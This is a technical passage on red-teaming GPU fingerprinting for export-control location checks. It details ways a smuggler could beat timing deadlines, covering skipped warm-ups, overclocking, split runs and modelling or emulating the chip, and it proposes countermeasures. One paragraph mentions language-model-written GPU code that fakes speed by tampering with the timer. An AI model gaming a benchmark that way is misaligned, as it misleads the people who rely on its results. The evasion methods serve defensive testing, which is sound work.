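The GPU also has to stop its other work during a check. When Monfared and colleagues ran 128 chains on a T4 alongside a 7-billion-parameter language model, the average time rose from 5.1 to 9.3 seconds. An honest owner who kept serving customers would miss any reasonable deadline. If the verifier extended the deadline by four seconds to accommodate such owners, it could no longer be used to check location.

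Another of their tests produced a much larger gap. They had an H100 compute a hash that reads at random from 60 GB of challenge data. When the data sat in the server's main memory instead of the GPU's own, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. That delay is equivalent to a distance of 35,000 km, so the test can distinguish the two cases over any network. But the gap is too large to help locate the chip. A GPU on the far side of the Earth with the data in its own memory would answer at most about 200 milliseconds late, still well ahead of a nearby GPU with the data in main memory. Monfared and colleagues mention location estimation only as a possible later use. They set no formal thresholds for any of their tests and say they have not quantified the false positive and false negative rates.

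### Where the prover can find time

A speed-up is useful only if the fingerprint stays within the distance θ that the verifier accepts. The prover can check this in private by running the official function and its own faster version on the genuine chip with the same seed, then comparing the two fingerprints. It can therefore find speed-ups by trial and error, without a theory of the hardware. The time-saving methods below follow from the printed code, but nobody has reported trying any of them on this function.

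The warm-up is the easiest part of the run to attack because, in the printed code, it does not use the seed. The prover can run it in advance, keep the GPU warm all day, and start at the first round when the seed arrives. The chip would be in the same state as in an official run, so the fingerprint should not change. Tee and Happel do not say how long the warm-up takes, but if it takes 7% of the run, skipping it would save enough time to hide a GPU anywhere on Earth. The verifier can easily fix this by sending the seed only after the GPU reports that it is warm.

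The deliberate delays are harder to remove because they largely determine which SM reaches the counter first. However, the fingerprint records only the order of arrival. If three SMs leave a synchronization point together and wait 50, 52 and 60 microseconds, the prover can have them wait 0, 2 and 10 microseconds instead, and they should arrive in the same order 50 microseconds sooner. The delays come from a pseudorandom generator, so anyone who has the seed can calculate the full timetable and cut every stretch in which all the SMs are idle. With 132 SMs, there may be few such stretches apart from those just after each synchronization. Removing the synchronization would also save time, but SMs could then build up larger leads over one another than the official program allows, which would probably change the fingerprint.

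Raising the clock rate may not change the fingerprint. If every part of the GPU ran 1% faster, every arrival would come 1% sooner and the order would stay the same. The B200 that Alpay and Alpay rented ran at 1.97 GHz, so a 1% increase would be only about 20 MHz. But the parts of a GPU need not share one clock. If only the SMs speed up, delays counted in SM clock cycles become shorter while the trip to the L2 cache does not, and some arrivals that were nearly tied could switch order.

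Better cooling can also speed up the computation, because a GPU lowers its clock when it gets too hot. This probably matters less here than in AI training, because only one thread per SM takes part in the race at a time, which uses little power. Cooling could also change the fingerprint, but nobody has yet tested how the fingerprint depends on temperature. The verifier can remove part of the speed advantage by keeping each chip well cooled during enrollment and running it at the highest clock Nvidia allows. If a chip were enrolled at a lower clock, its owner could run it faster later and would have extra time for years.

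The prover can also gain time by using faster equipment around the GPU. The verifier's timing includes how long the host machine takes to start the program and collect the results, and how long the network takes to transfer the fingerprint. Suppose a run has 1,000 rounds, each producing 132 four-byte results. The fingerprint is then 528,000 bytes long, and sending it takes 4.2 milliseconds at one gigabit per second but only 0.4 at ten. If the deadline allowed for the slower connection, the time saved by a prover with the faster one would cover an extra 380 km of distance. Sending a short hash instead would avoid this, and Monfared and colleagues have their GPU return a single hash of all its solutions. A fingerprint verifier could ask for a hash by the deadline and the full list afterwards, check that the two agree, and then compare the list with its record.

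### Sharing the race with another GPU

The prover may not need the genuine chip for the whole run. Each of the 132 SMs adds 1 to the counter in every round, so after r rounds the counter is 132 × r. A second H200 can therefore start at a synchronization point near the end, with its counter set to the correct value and its random generator already advanced. The genuine chip runs the first 93% of the rounds while the second GPU runs the last 7%, and the prover joins the two lists. This saves 7% of the time, which is enough to cover the signal delay over any distance on Earth.

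The distance between fingerprints is a sum over positions, so the cost of this is easy to estimate. Take again the invented figures of 100 for a typical genuine response and 500 for another GPU. The combined list would lie at a distance of about

0.93 × 100 + 0.07 × 500 = 128

That passes even the strict limit of 150, which already rejected one genuine response in 50. The result could be better or worse with real data. The second GPU's segment might fit badly if leads carry over from the earlier rounds in a way that a fresh start does not reproduce.

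A verifier can defend against this by checking each segment of the fingerprint separately. The copied part would then stand out, because in these figures it is five times as far from the record as it should be. However, short segments are noisier than the whole list, so each needs a relatively wider limit. Testers also need to specify θ when they measure speed, because a generous θ lets the prover finish sooner by being less accurate.

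### Rewriting the code

There may be a faster way to compute the same fingerprint than the official program. Tee and Happel refined their program to produce a strong fingerprint and do not report trying to make it fast. On some tasks, writing code by hand can greatly increase speed. For SAGE, an attestation system for Nvidia's A100, Ivanov and colleagues wrote the checksum directly in the GPU's binary instructions. They found it about 230% faster than the same code put through Nvidia's assembler at the highest optimization setting. Taken literally, that is 3.3 times the speed, or a 70% shorter run time.

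Optimizing a fingerprinting function would probably save much less time than optimizing SAGE's checksum. The checksum consists of arithmetic that a programmer can rearrange to keep the chip busy, while the race consists of waits, atomic operations and trips to a shared cache, which better instructions barely speed up. But a 0.9% speedup is enough to make up the difference between Kuala Lumpur and Guangzhou. Changing the instructions just before the atomic operation would also shift the SMs' arrival times. If all SMs shift equally, their order should stay the same, and the prover can discard any change that alters it.

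The search for a faster method is well suited to automation because every attempt gets two clear scores, its run time and its distance from the genuine fingerprint. Language models already write GPU programs, and *KernelAudit* (2026) examines the tests that decide whether such a program is correct and faster. A program can appear fast by tampering with the timer, so *KernelAudit* records which timing functions are in place before loading a program to detect whether the program replaces them. Such tampering would fail in a location check, where the timer runs on the verifier's server, but it could easily mislead a red team that let a model search for speed-ups overnight.

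*KernelAudit* also times a reference program against itself to check whether the measurements are stable enough to support a claimed speed-up. The ratio of the two times should be 1, and the test accepts a 95% interval up to 0.1 wide. That may be precise enough for choosing between two programs, but 10% of 2.9 seconds is 290 milliseconds, which is longer than the delay from the longest detour on Earth. A red team that adopted this standard could miss a speed-up large enough to defeat the scheme. To resolve distances of 100 km with a 2.9-second function, the team has to measure run times to within one part in 2,900.

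### Leaving the chip no spare time

Software-based attestation has faced the same problem since the early 2000s. Altered software needs extra instructions to produce the right checksum, and the extra time reveals the attack unless the attacker finds a faster way to compute the checksum. The attacker uses the time saved to hide malicious code, while a smuggler would use it to hide kilometres of extra distance.

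Ivanov and colleagues trace the approach back through two earlier systems. SWATT, from 2004, reads a device's memory in a pseudorandom order. Altered code must check before every read whether it will hit a location the attacker changed, and these checks add up to a noticeable delay. SWATT covers the entire memory, so it is very slow on large machines. Pioneer, presented by Seshadri, Luk and colleagues in 2005, computes a checksum of only the verification program, which then runs other code without tampering. They designed the checksum closely around Intel's Pentium 4, so that any manipulation would noticeably slow the calculation. The idea is still in use, for instance in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025), which looks for malware by its effect on timing.

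SAGE applies it to the A100, which has 108 SMs. Its checksum program starts 2,048 threads on each SM and uses all the registers, which hold the numbers the threads are working on. At each step, a thread reads from an address that depends on the checksum so far. Each read takes 250 to 500 clock cycles, during which the thread performs additions and shifts, alternating between two arithmetic pipelines to keep both busy. The best version reaches 99% of the GPU's peak performance, so an attacker has almost no spare cycles for anything else.

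Ivanov and colleagues then tested how small a change to the code they could detect by timing it. The main loop had 428 instructions and ran 100,000 times. Over 100 runs, it took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. They set the threshold at 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or 0.4964 seconds, and expected this to reject about 0.5% of honest runs. When they added a single instruction that does nothing, the average rose to 0.4977 seconds, and the minimum they report was 0.4966, just over the threshold. By this measure, an attacker cannot add even one instruction to the loop without being detected.

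The standard deviation of 0.9 milliseconds corresponds to 90 km, and the margin up to the threshold corresponds to 230 km, which would be precise enough for export controls. This shows that a GPU can run a suitable program with very regular timing. But the experiment only tested whether SAGE notices a slower run, and a smuggler would want a faster one to hide extra distance. Because the program already runs at 99% of peak, someone running the same instructions at the same clock speed could save at most about 5 milliseconds, or 500 km. Raising the clock speed by 5% would save 23.5 milliseconds and hide 2,350 km.

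SAGE assumes this cannot happen. Its local verifier knows the GPU's model, number of cores, memory layout and clock speed. In the 2022 version of the work, Ivanov and colleagues allowed the adversary physical access to all the hardware, but not attacks on the chip itself. The 2023 version considers only remote attackers, who can change any software but not the hardware. A smuggler, however, owns the hardware and can choose the clock speed, cooling and host machine, and the verifier may be hundreds of kilometres away.

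Keeping the GPU fully occupied was also difficult when SAGE's checksum program modified its own instructions as it ran. This stronger protection is needed to stop an attacker from running an altered copy while checksumming the original. With self-modification, the program reached only 75% of peak because the A100 could not load the changed instructions fast enough. An extra inner loop brought it back to 100%, but the verifier's processor then needed 8 to 39 minutes to recompute the checksum, which Ivanov and colleagues consider impractical. They say this degree of control is very hard to achieve without Nvidia's help.

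Even 100% utilization does not prove that a program is optimal, since fewer instructions might produce the same result. SAGE discourages such shortcuts by interrupting its arithmetic with unpredictable memory reads. Ivanov and colleagues point to a stronger approach by Gligor and Woo, who built checksums from polynomials and used Horner's rule, a way of nesting the multiplications and additions, to show that no faster evaluation exists. Nobody has yet extended that result to GPUs, and it concerns arithmetic. There is no comparable theorem about how quickly 132 SMs can compete for a counter.

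### Why a fingerprint cannot simply copy SAGE

SAGE gets much of its protection from chaining. Each memory address depends on the checksum so far, so an attacker can't skip ahead or give the second half of the work to another GPU. Chaining would also stop an attacker from splitting the race between two GPUs, if each SM's next delay depended on the counter value it had just received. The second H200 could not start near the end, because nobody would know the delays until the genuine chip reached that point.

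But chaining requires every step to give the same result each time, as a checksum does, and a physical race sometimes goes the other way on the same chip. In a chained race, one changed result would alter the next delay, then other SMs' places in the queue, and soon the rest of the run, so the genuine chip would no longer match its own record. A designer could let only the clear results influence later delays, but all H200s largely share those results, so a second H200 could supply them.

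Filling the idle time is more promising. The threads left idle in each round could compute a SAGE-style checksum of the fingerprinting program, so that rewritten code would give a wrong or late checksum. The extra traffic might disturb the race. Encouragingly, the timing maps Alpay and Alpay recorded hardly changed on fully loaded GPUs, but those maps show average reading times, which are steadier than the outcome of a close race.

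A designer could also drop the delays and let all the SMs add to the counter as fast as the L2 cache accepts their requests. The cache's speed would then determine the run time, and rewriting the code could not shorten it much. But the seed would lose most of its influence, and if every seed produced nearly the same queue, the decoy could return a stored answer. The seed would have to act in some other way, perhaps by choosing which SMs take part in each round.

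### Shortening the timed phase

All the distances above grow with the run time, so the most direct remedy is to make the run shorter:

| Run time | 0.1% saved | 1% saved | 10% saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.9 s | 290 km | 2,900 km | anywhere on Earth |
| 290 ms | 29 km | 290 km | 2,900 km |
| 29 ms | 3 km | 29 km | 290 km |

Ivanov and colleagues use the same remedy against an attacker who forwards SAGE's challenge to a more powerful GPU elsewhere. They reduce the number of loops until the time that GPU could save is less than the network delay.

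Stefan Brands and David Chaum applied this idea in 1993 in the original distance-bounding protocol, where the device's timed computation is almost instant. The device first commits to a list of secret random bits. The verifier then sends it one random bit at a time, and the device immediately replies with that bit combined with the next secret one. An impostor who has to guess is right half the time, so the chance of passing n rounds is 1 in 2ⁿ. The device signs the whole exchange after the timed rounds, because signing is slow.

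A smuggler could defeat this arrangement by having the chip send its secret bits to the decoy beforehand and sign from China with no time limit. The timed phase must therefore include the step that only the genuine chip can perform. For a fingerprint, that step is the race, so the timed phase must last at least as long as the shortest race that still identifies the chip.

Shortening the race makes chips harder to tell apart. If the rounds were independent, the difference between two chips would grow in proportion to the number of rounds and the random noise only with its square root, so a run 100 times shorter would separate them one tenth as well. If the full run put them eight standard deviations apart (an invented figure), a 29-millisecond run would put them only 0.8 apart, far too little to identify a chip. The verifier could restore the separation of eight by sending 100 different seeds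 one after another, timing each reply separately, and adding up the fingerprint distances. A prover who saved 1% of the time on each run would then hide only 29 km of physical distance.

On this estimate, replacing one long run with 100 short ones would add little to the verifier's work. The short runs take the same total GPU time as the long run, both at enrolment and at each check, plus the time to start each run and make 100 trips across the network. The verifier would have to store 100 times as many seeds. It would also have to count every late reply as wrong, because accepting some late replies would let the distant chip supply those answers.

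The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the rounds are independent. Small leads can accumulate, so some differences between chips may appear only after many rounds. Races between GPU cores can also be extremely noisy. SAGE uses races for shared variables to generate random numbers, and the output passed the standard tests of randomness. Tee and Happel found a kind of race whose results repeat well, but they report accuracy only for complete runs. A first test could use their published data to measure how often the closest match still comes from the right GPU when every fingerprint is cut to its first 1% of rounds.

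Whatever the run's length, the verifier should base C on the fastest time in which testers have obtained an acceptable fingerprint, and make the program that achieved it the official one. If testers find a speed-up, the verifier can usually keep its enrolment records, distribute the faster program and bring the deadline forward, because a speed-up helps the prover only if the fingerprint stays within θ. The verifier can't counter overclocking beyond Nvidia's limits in this way, because honest owners would have to overclock too. A prover who gains 5% by overclocking keeps an advantage of about 14,000 km on a 2.9-second run, or 140 km on a 29-millisecond run.

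## Testing whether answers can be predicted from earlier answers

A decoy that has no stored answer and no time to consult the genuine chip may still be able to calculate the answer. While the prover has the chip, it records the responses to many seeds and fits a statistical model to them, which the decoy then uses to predict the response to a new seed. Modelling attacks like this have defeated many electronic PUFs, including designs with far more challenges than anyone could record. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026), a review of hardware security methods, therefore recommends measuring resistance to modelling directly instead of inferring it from the number of possible challenges.

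### A race described by 65 numbers

The arbiter PUF, which dates from 2002, is the standard example. In this small circuit, two electrical signals start together and race through a row of stages, often 64 or 128. Each stage receives one bit of the challenge, and the signals carry straight on if the bit is +1 or swap tracks if it is −1. At the end, a component called the arbiter records which signal arrived first, and that single bit is the response. The two tracks have the same layout, so only manufacturing variation determines which signal arrives first. With 64 stages there are 2⁶⁴ challenges, about 18 billion billion.

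The weakness is that the delays simply add up. Let Dᵢ be the difference in delay between the upper and lower signals after stage i, and cᵢ the challenge bit for that stage. A straight stage adds a small difference sᵢ. A crossed stage reverses the existing difference and adds another one, xᵢ:

Dᵢ = Dᵢ₋₁ + sᵢ  if cᵢ = +1

Dᵢ = −Dᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ  if cᵢ = −1

With hᵢ = (sᵢ − xᵢ)/2 and mᵢ = (sᵢ + xᵢ)/2, both cases fit on one line:

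Dᵢ = cᵢ × (Dᵢ₋₁ + hᵢ) + mᵢ

For a PUF with only two stages, starting from D₀ = 0, this gives

D₂ = c₁c₂ × h₁ + c₂ × (m₁ + h₂) + m₂

The attacker knows c₁ and c₂. The three unknowns, h₁, m₁ + h₂ and m₂, are fixed for each chip. The same substitution for k stages gives

D = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + wₖΦₖ + wₖ₊₁, where Φᵢ = cᵢ × cᵢ₊₁ × … × cₖ

The response is the sign of D. Anyone can compute the Φs from the challenge, so the only unknowns in a 64-stage arbiter PUF are its 65 fixed weights, however many challenges it accepts.

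To find the weights, Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, used logistic regression. The program starts with arbitrary weights, calculates D for each recorded challenge, and treats a response t (+1 or −1) as having probability 1/(1 + e^(−tD)). It then adjusts the weights step by step to make the recorded responses as likely as possible. For 64 stages, 640 responses were enough to predict new ones with 95% accuracy, after a hundredth of a second of training on a consumer PC. With 18,050 responses and 0.6 seconds, accuracy rose to 99.9%. The number of responses needed for an error rate ε was roughly

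N ≈ 0.5 × (k + 1) / ε

so halving the error takes only twice as much data.

A model with 95% accuracy can impersonate the chip, because a real 64-stage arbiter PUF changes about 5% of its answers when the temperature shifts by 45 °C, and a verifier has to tolerate that. The 2010 attacks used simulated PUFs, but Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues later confirmed them with measurements from real silicon in *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*. *Machine learning attacks on 65nm Arbiter PUFs* reports a 90% accurate model of a real 64-stage PUF, built from 500 responses.

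### Hiding several races behind one bit

The first modelling attacks appeared in 2004. According to *Efficient Power and Timing Side Channels for Physical Unclonable Functions*, researchers thought at the time that a simple non-linear addition to the circuit would stop these attacks. The most popular design of this kind was the XOR arbiter PUF, introduced in 2007. It runs several arbiter PUFs side by side and outputs 1 if an odd number of them output 1. An attacker sees only this combined bit, which doesn't directly reveal the output of any single arbiter PUF.

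The 2010 attacks also worked on small versions of this design, but the cost grew quickly. These are the figures for 64 stages and 99% accuracy:

| Arbiter PUFs combined | Responses needed | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2,555 | 0.13 seconds |
| 4 | 12,000 | 3 min 42 s |
| 5 | 80,000 | 2 h 8 min |
| 6 | 200,000 | 31 hours |

The program spends most of its time on failed attempts. When several races are multiplied together, it can reach weights that fit the data poorly but that no small adjustment improves. It then has to restart from new random weights. Rührmair and colleagues reported no successful attack for six arbiters with 128 stages.

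However, designers could not add arbiters without limit, because each one adds noise. If one arbiter's output flips, the combined bit flips too. In simulations of 128-stage PUFs whose single arbiters were correct 98% of the time, a combination of eight was correct 86% of the time and a combination of 32 only 64%.

### Learning from the noise

Becker's *The Gap Between Promise and Reality* (2015) used this noise as data. The attacker sends each challenge several times and notes whether the response ever changes. Responses that change probably come from close races, where D is near zero, and stable ones probably come from clear wins. The attacker so learns something about the size of D as well as its sign.

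This lets an attacker target the arbiters one at a time. The program tries a set of weights for a single arbiter, predicts which challenges should give it a close race, and checks how well the prediction correlates with the observed flips. Flips caused by the other arbiters only add noise to the correlation. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the best sets of weights, varies them at random and tests them again. Once it has found the weights for one arbiter, it searches for the next. With 2 million simulated responses, Becker modelled a combination of 32 arbiters, which the older method could not have done. The data this attack needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of arbiters, whereas in Becker's presentation of the work the older method needs 12,000 responses for four arbiters, 90,000 for five and 750,000 for six.

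Becker attacked the XOR arbiter PUF eight years after it was proposed, and found that noisier chips were easier to attack. With eight arbiters combined, the attack needed 2.5 million responses when each arbiter was 99.8% reliable, but only 300,000 when each was 98% reliable.

Becker also attacked a commercial product, a radio tag with a built-in PUF marketed for access control and for combating counterfeit medicines. The tag XORed four answers from one arbiter PUF, and the older kind of attack was enough to clone it. Becker collected 1,024 response bits in 172 milliseconds, trained a model in about 40 seconds on a laptop, and loaded it onto a programmable card costing less than $25. The clone's answers differed from the expected ones in about 20% of bits, but genuine tags had a similar mismatch, so the official test software accepted the clone.

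One response was to remove the noise by repeating each arbiter's race and deciding its answer by majority vote. Wisiol, Graebnitz and colleagues proved that this method can keep an XOR PUF stable with any number of arbiters, and they knew of no attack that could model such a PUF efficiently. Another proposal put an interface around the PUF that never answers the same challenge twice.

A later attack defeated both repairs. *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs without reliability information* (2023) describes a way to detect close races even when the PUF never makes a mistake, by sending similar challenges instead of identical ones. This can work because, in the formula for D, flipping the neighbouring bits cᵢ₋₁ and cᵢ changes the sign of Φᵢ and leaves every other Φ unchanged, so D shifts by exactly 2wᵢ. If the response changes, the original D must have been smaller in magnitude than this shift. The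 attack succeeded in simulation and on a reprogrammable chip. A journal version, *Breaking XOR arbiter PUFs with chosen challenge attack* (2025), presents it as a way to overcome both repairs.

### The interpose PUF

Nguyen, Sahoo and colleagues changed the structure instead. Their 2018 interpose PUF uses two XOR arbiter PUFs in sequence. The circuit inserts the upper PUF's answer into the middle of the challenge and passes the result to the lower PUF. The lower PUF's answer is the response. An attacker does not know the inserted bit, so logistic regression lacks part of its input. The inserted bit also disrupts Becker's method. Nguyen and colleagues argued from mathematical analysis and experiments that the leading attacks of the time would fail.

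Wisiol, Mühl and colleagues (2020), in *Splitting the Interpose PUF*, guessed the missing bit at random. In about half of cases the bit makes no difference to the response, and in the other half the guess is right half the time, so 75% of the training data is correct. The errors are random, so logistic regression can still find the lower PUF's weights, often with an accuracy well above 90%. For each recorded challenge, the attacker then tries both values of the inserted bit in the lower model. Where only one value gives the recorded response, that value is probably the upper PUF's answer. These answers are enough to train a model of the upper PUF, which then supplies better guesses for retraining the lower one.

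Wisiol and colleagues posted a first version of their attack on the interpose PUF on 23 December 2019, four months after the design appeared in a journal. Three of the design's six inventors helped write the attack paper. The attack broke small versions of the PUF in minutes, using about 500,000 responses. The largest version, with one arbiter in the upper layer and nine in the lower, took 750 million responses and about eight weeks of computing, and only 26% of attempts succeeded. A PUF that answers a million challenges a second would still produce that many responses in 12.5 minutes. All the data came from simulations.

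They could not break a version with ten lower arbiters, which the inventors had recommended, or versions with 512-bit challenges. But a standard neural network with no knowledge of the circuit modelled all five modifications of the design that they tried, in the sizes tested, from 2 to 40 million responses. They also remark, without demonstrating it, that an unconditional proof of security for such a PUF would seem to settle whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science. If so, designers can only keep testing against the best attacks known.

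### Designs that have not fallen yet

PUF designs have continued to be proposed and then broken. In *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026) list the heterogeneous feed-forward PUF, which was proposed in 2020 and broken in 2024. They describe the configurable tristate PUF, which switches between several kinds of circuit depending on the challenge, as currently "secure" (the quotation marks are theirs). They point out that a new design often looks strong only because nobody has yet adapted an attack to it. They also found that uniqueness, randomness and similar statistics are poor predictors of resistance to modelling. This applies directly to GPU fingerprints, because almost all the results published on them so far are statistics of this kind.

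Fei and colleagues propose to measure predictability without running any particular attack. They consider all the PUFs that could have produced the recorded responses and estimate how often those PUFs would give the same answer to a new challenge. If nearly all of them would, an ideal attacker could predict the answer. This is feasible for an arbiter PUF because its formula describes every possible chip. To apply the method to H200 GPUs, somebody would first have to describe how they can differ from one another.

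### What carries over to a GPU

Tee and Happel's function is also a race, with 132 competitors instead of two. Suppose that SM a always takes oₐ longer than average to reach the counter, and that the seed makes it wait for dₐ first. It then beats SM b if

dₐ + oₐ < d_b + o_b

Anyone with the seed can compute the waits from the public code, so each recorded result constrains the difference between two unknown offsets, much as each arbiter response constrains the weights. If nothing else affected the results, 132 numbers would fully describe a chip's fingerprinting behaviour, and a decoy could store them in a file of a few hundred bytes.

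There is some evidence for stable offsets of this kind. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* compares how long each SM takes to read from the L2 cache on two L40s. The averages were almost the same (277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles), and the patterns across SMs correlated at 0.63. This suggests that one chip's pattern accounts for about 40% (0.63²) of the variation in the other's, leaving 60% specific to the chip. The chip-specific part was also repeatable. A program that used one L40's map to identify which SM it was running on was right 98.6% of the time on that L40, but 0% of the time when it used the other L40's map. This repeatability makes a fingerprint useful, but it also gives an attacker a pattern to learn. However, the offsets might behave differently in a race for a counter than in reads from a cache.

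A GPU response also contains far more data than an arbiter's single bit. Each round puts 132 SMs in order, and that order can hold up to 744 bits. With 1,000 rounds per run, as in the earlier example, about 1,000 runs could hold as many bits as the 750 million responses in the largest attack on the interpose PUF. The GPU would produce them in about 50 minutes. Much of this data would be redundant, because the waits alone decide many of the results. Still, the function's slowness offers little protection against modelling, although it protects well against plain recording.

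The smuggler can also collect better data than most PUF attackers, because they can repeat a seed as often as they like. If two SMs swap places between runs with the same seed, they probably reached the counter at nearly the same time, which gives the difference between their offsets almost directly. This is Becker's trick applied to a GPU. The smuggler can also choose the challenges. *Active learning for fast and slow modeling attacks on Arbiter PUFs* (Dumoulin, Rao and Devroye, 2023) studies how an attacker can select the challenges most useful for training a model. On a GPU, choosing seeds gives little control over the waits, because the seed passes through a random number generator. But the smuggler owns the machine and can edit the program to set the waits directly. They can then lengthen one SM's wait by small steps until it starts to reach the counter after another SM, and read off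 the difference between their offsets.

Hashing the response inside the PUF protects some PUFs from modelling, because the attacker never sees the raw values. But on a GPU the hash would run as ordinary software, so the prover could read the values before hashing them.

Other features of the GPU race make it harder to model. SMs that reach the cache at the same moment have to wait for each other, so an SM's delay may depend on which others are in the queue. With 132 SMs there are 8,646 pairs, and how two SMs delay each other may change when a third joins the queue. Leads can also carry over from one round to the next, so an early prediction error may make all later predictions wrong until the next synchronization.

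The closest precedent for this is the feed-forward arbiter PUF, in which the result of an early race sets a switch for a later one. Logistic regression failed on it except in simple cases, but Rührmair and colleagues reached 99.5% accuracy on a simulated version with 64 stages and eight such connections, using an evolutionary algorithm and 50,000 responses. They already knew the circuit's layout and only had to find its delays. Nobody outside Nvidia has a comparable description of the queue in front of an H200's L2 cache.

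### How close a prediction has to come

The forger needs to predict the whole list of counter values only to within the accepted distance θ. Other genuine H200s at the permitted site can supply much of the list, because they can run the seed in parallel when it arrives and finish within the normal 2.9 seconds. The decoy then adjusts their answers to resemble the missing chip's, which takes very little time.

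Leaving a few H200s behind makes sense if they can answer for many chips. Eight H200s could answer for thousands of chips in China if the verifier checks the chips one at a time, but if it challenges all the chips at once with different seeds, the eight can answer at most eight challenges in time.

The invented figures from the earlier examples give an idea of the accuracy required. A typical genuine response lies at a distance of 100 from the chip's record and another GPU's response at 500. Assume that each response is the sum of a part common to all H200s, the chip's own pattern and random noise, and that the patterns and the noise are independent and follow bell curves. The expected distances are then:

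| What the prediction contains | Distance from the record |
| --- | --- |
| One other H200's response | 500 |
| Average of 7 other H200s | 378 |
| Average of very many other H200s | 354 |
| That average, plus half of the chip's own pattern | 255 |
| That average, plus 90% of the chip's own pattern | 130 |
| That average, plus all of the chip's own pattern | 71 |

"Half" and "90%" are shares of the pattern's variance that the model predicts. Another GPU differs from the target by both its own pattern and the target's. Averaging many GPUs helps because their individual patterns cancel out. If the limit is 400, a forger who has never measured the target chip can pass with the average of seven others. If the limit is 150, the forger has to predict about 85% of the variance in the target's own pattern. A perfect model would usually come closer to the record than the chip itself, because the model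 adds no fresh noise.

The verifier can stop plain averages by also requiring the response to be closer to the target's record than to any other chip's, because an average lies about equally far from all the chips that did not contribute to it. But this rule would not stop a forger who predicts half of the target's pattern, because that forgery lies at a distance of 255 from the target and about 430 from any other chip outside the average. Only a strict limit on the distance from the target would reject it.

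### A prediction test

No published modelling attack on any GPU fingerprint has come to light. A simple first attempt would combine other GPUs' answers with the target's SM offsets:

1. The tester picks a target GPU and sets aside its responses to one seed.
2. For that seed, the tester takes the median of the other GPUs' values at every position in the fingerprint. The median is a better choice than the mean here because the verifier adds up absolute differences, and the median minimizes that sum.
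3. The tester calculates the same medians for all the remaining seeds and subtracts them from the target's responses. Averaging what is left over all rounds and seeds gives one offset for each SM.
4. Adding these offsets to the medians from step 2 gives the prediction.
5. The tester measures the distance from the prediction to the target's real responses.

In symbols, the prediction for seed s, SM j and round r is

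p(s, j, r) = M(s, j, r) + o(j)

where M is the median of the other GPUs and o(j) is the average of f(s′, j, r′) − M(s′, j, r′) over all rounds r′ and all seeds s′ other than s. The tester repeats this for every GPU and every seed.

The tester has to choose θ from the distances between repeated runs on the same GPU, for instance as the limit that rejects 1% of genuine responses. The result is the share of predictions within θ. The tester should also report the distances for predictions from the medians alone, because comparing them with the distances for the full predictions shows how much the offsets contribute. If the offsets help but not enough, the tester could next let each SM's offset grow with the number of rounds since the last synchronization, to allow for leads that carry over.

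### What the published data could show

Tee and Happel's data from eight GPUs with 16 seeds each would allow 128 predictions, each using the seven other GPUs for the medians and the 15 other seeds for the offsets. If the runs have 1,000 rounds, each offset would be an average of at least 15,000 values, which should be plenty for a model with 132 unknowns.

If a fair share of the 128 predictions fell within a realistic limit, the forgery would have succeeded, and the present function would be unsafe against anyone with a few other H200s and less than a minute of recordings from the target. The verifier might still save part of the scheme by ignoring the positions that the model predicts well, if the remaining positions were enough to tell the chips apart.

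A failure would be much weaker evidence than a success. Even if none of 128 independent predictions passed, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. The uncertainty is larger here because the predictions all come from the same eight chips and so are not independent. The failure would also apply only to a model with fixed offsets. The tester could learn more by training on 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 15 seeds. If the error is still falling at 15, more data would probably improve the forgery. If it levels off early, only a different model could do better.

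Tee and Happel's larger set has 24 GPUs, two seeds and ten runs of each. A tester could take medians over the 23 other GPUs to measure how much an attacker gains from averaging over more chips. The ten runs also show how much each GPU's responses vary, which the tester needs to know to set θ. But the set leaves only one seed for learning the offsets. Neither set has runs in which an attacker chose the waits to expose the offsets, and 16 seeds are far too few to show what a neural network could learn about queues.

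A smuggler would have much more data than this. An H200 can run nearly 30,000 seeds in one day. A tester who rented eight H200s for a day and ran the same seeds on all of them would use 192 GPU-hours and have almost 2,000 times as many seeds as the published set. The tester could then train a neural network on the differences between the GPUs and check its predictions on thousands of seeds left out of training.

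## Testing whether the chip can be emulated

An emulator computes each answer from scratch by simulating every SM's request to the counter, in software or on other hardware, whereas a modelling attack looks for patterns in recorded answers. A forger needs an emulator that is accurate enough to stay within θ and fast enough to meet the deadline, and a red team should test accuracy and speed separately. The best public simulators miss the deadline by so much that their failure doesn't show how well a simpler, faster emulator would do.

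### Simulating every clock cycle

Researchers who study GPU design use cycle-level simulators, programs that track the state of the GPU's schedulers, caches and queues and update it every clock cycle. These simulators run extremely slowly because a modern data-centre GPU has more than a hundred streaming multiprocessors (SMs) and goes through nearly two billion cycles a second.

*Accel-Sim* (Khairy, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard public simulator for Nvidia chips. The simulator usually works from a trace, a recording of the instructions that a program executed on a real GPU, and processed 12,500 instructions a second this way. It can also execute the program itself, at about 6,000 instructions a second. A forger would probably need the slower method, because a fingerprint consists of values that the race writes into memory. Khairy and colleagues say that anything depending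 on such values, or on synchronization across the whole GPU, is very hard or impossible to study from traces.

*Architecting the Next Generation of Asynchronous, Distributed GPUs for the AI Era* (Pan, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, Accel-Sim 2.0, which covers the H200's generation of chips (Hopper) and the next one (Blackwell). It processes 27,500 warp instructions a second, where a warp is a group of threads that execute the same instruction together. The simulator in *Sim-FA* (Zhou, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gains speed by treating four warps as a single unit and modeling only the parts of the GPU that determine how fast large matrix calculations run. On 23 matrix multiplications, it was on average 7.4 times as fast as Accel-Sim 2.0.

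Sim-FA simulates between 4,000 and 5,800 clock cycles per second. Zhou and colleagues compared it with an H800, a close relative of the H200, running at 1.83 GHz. At that clock rate, Tee and Happel's 2.9-second function takes

2.9 s × 1.83 billion cycles/s ≈ 5.3 billion cycles

and simulating them would take

5.3 billion ÷ 5,800 per second ≈ 915,000 s ≈ 10.6 days

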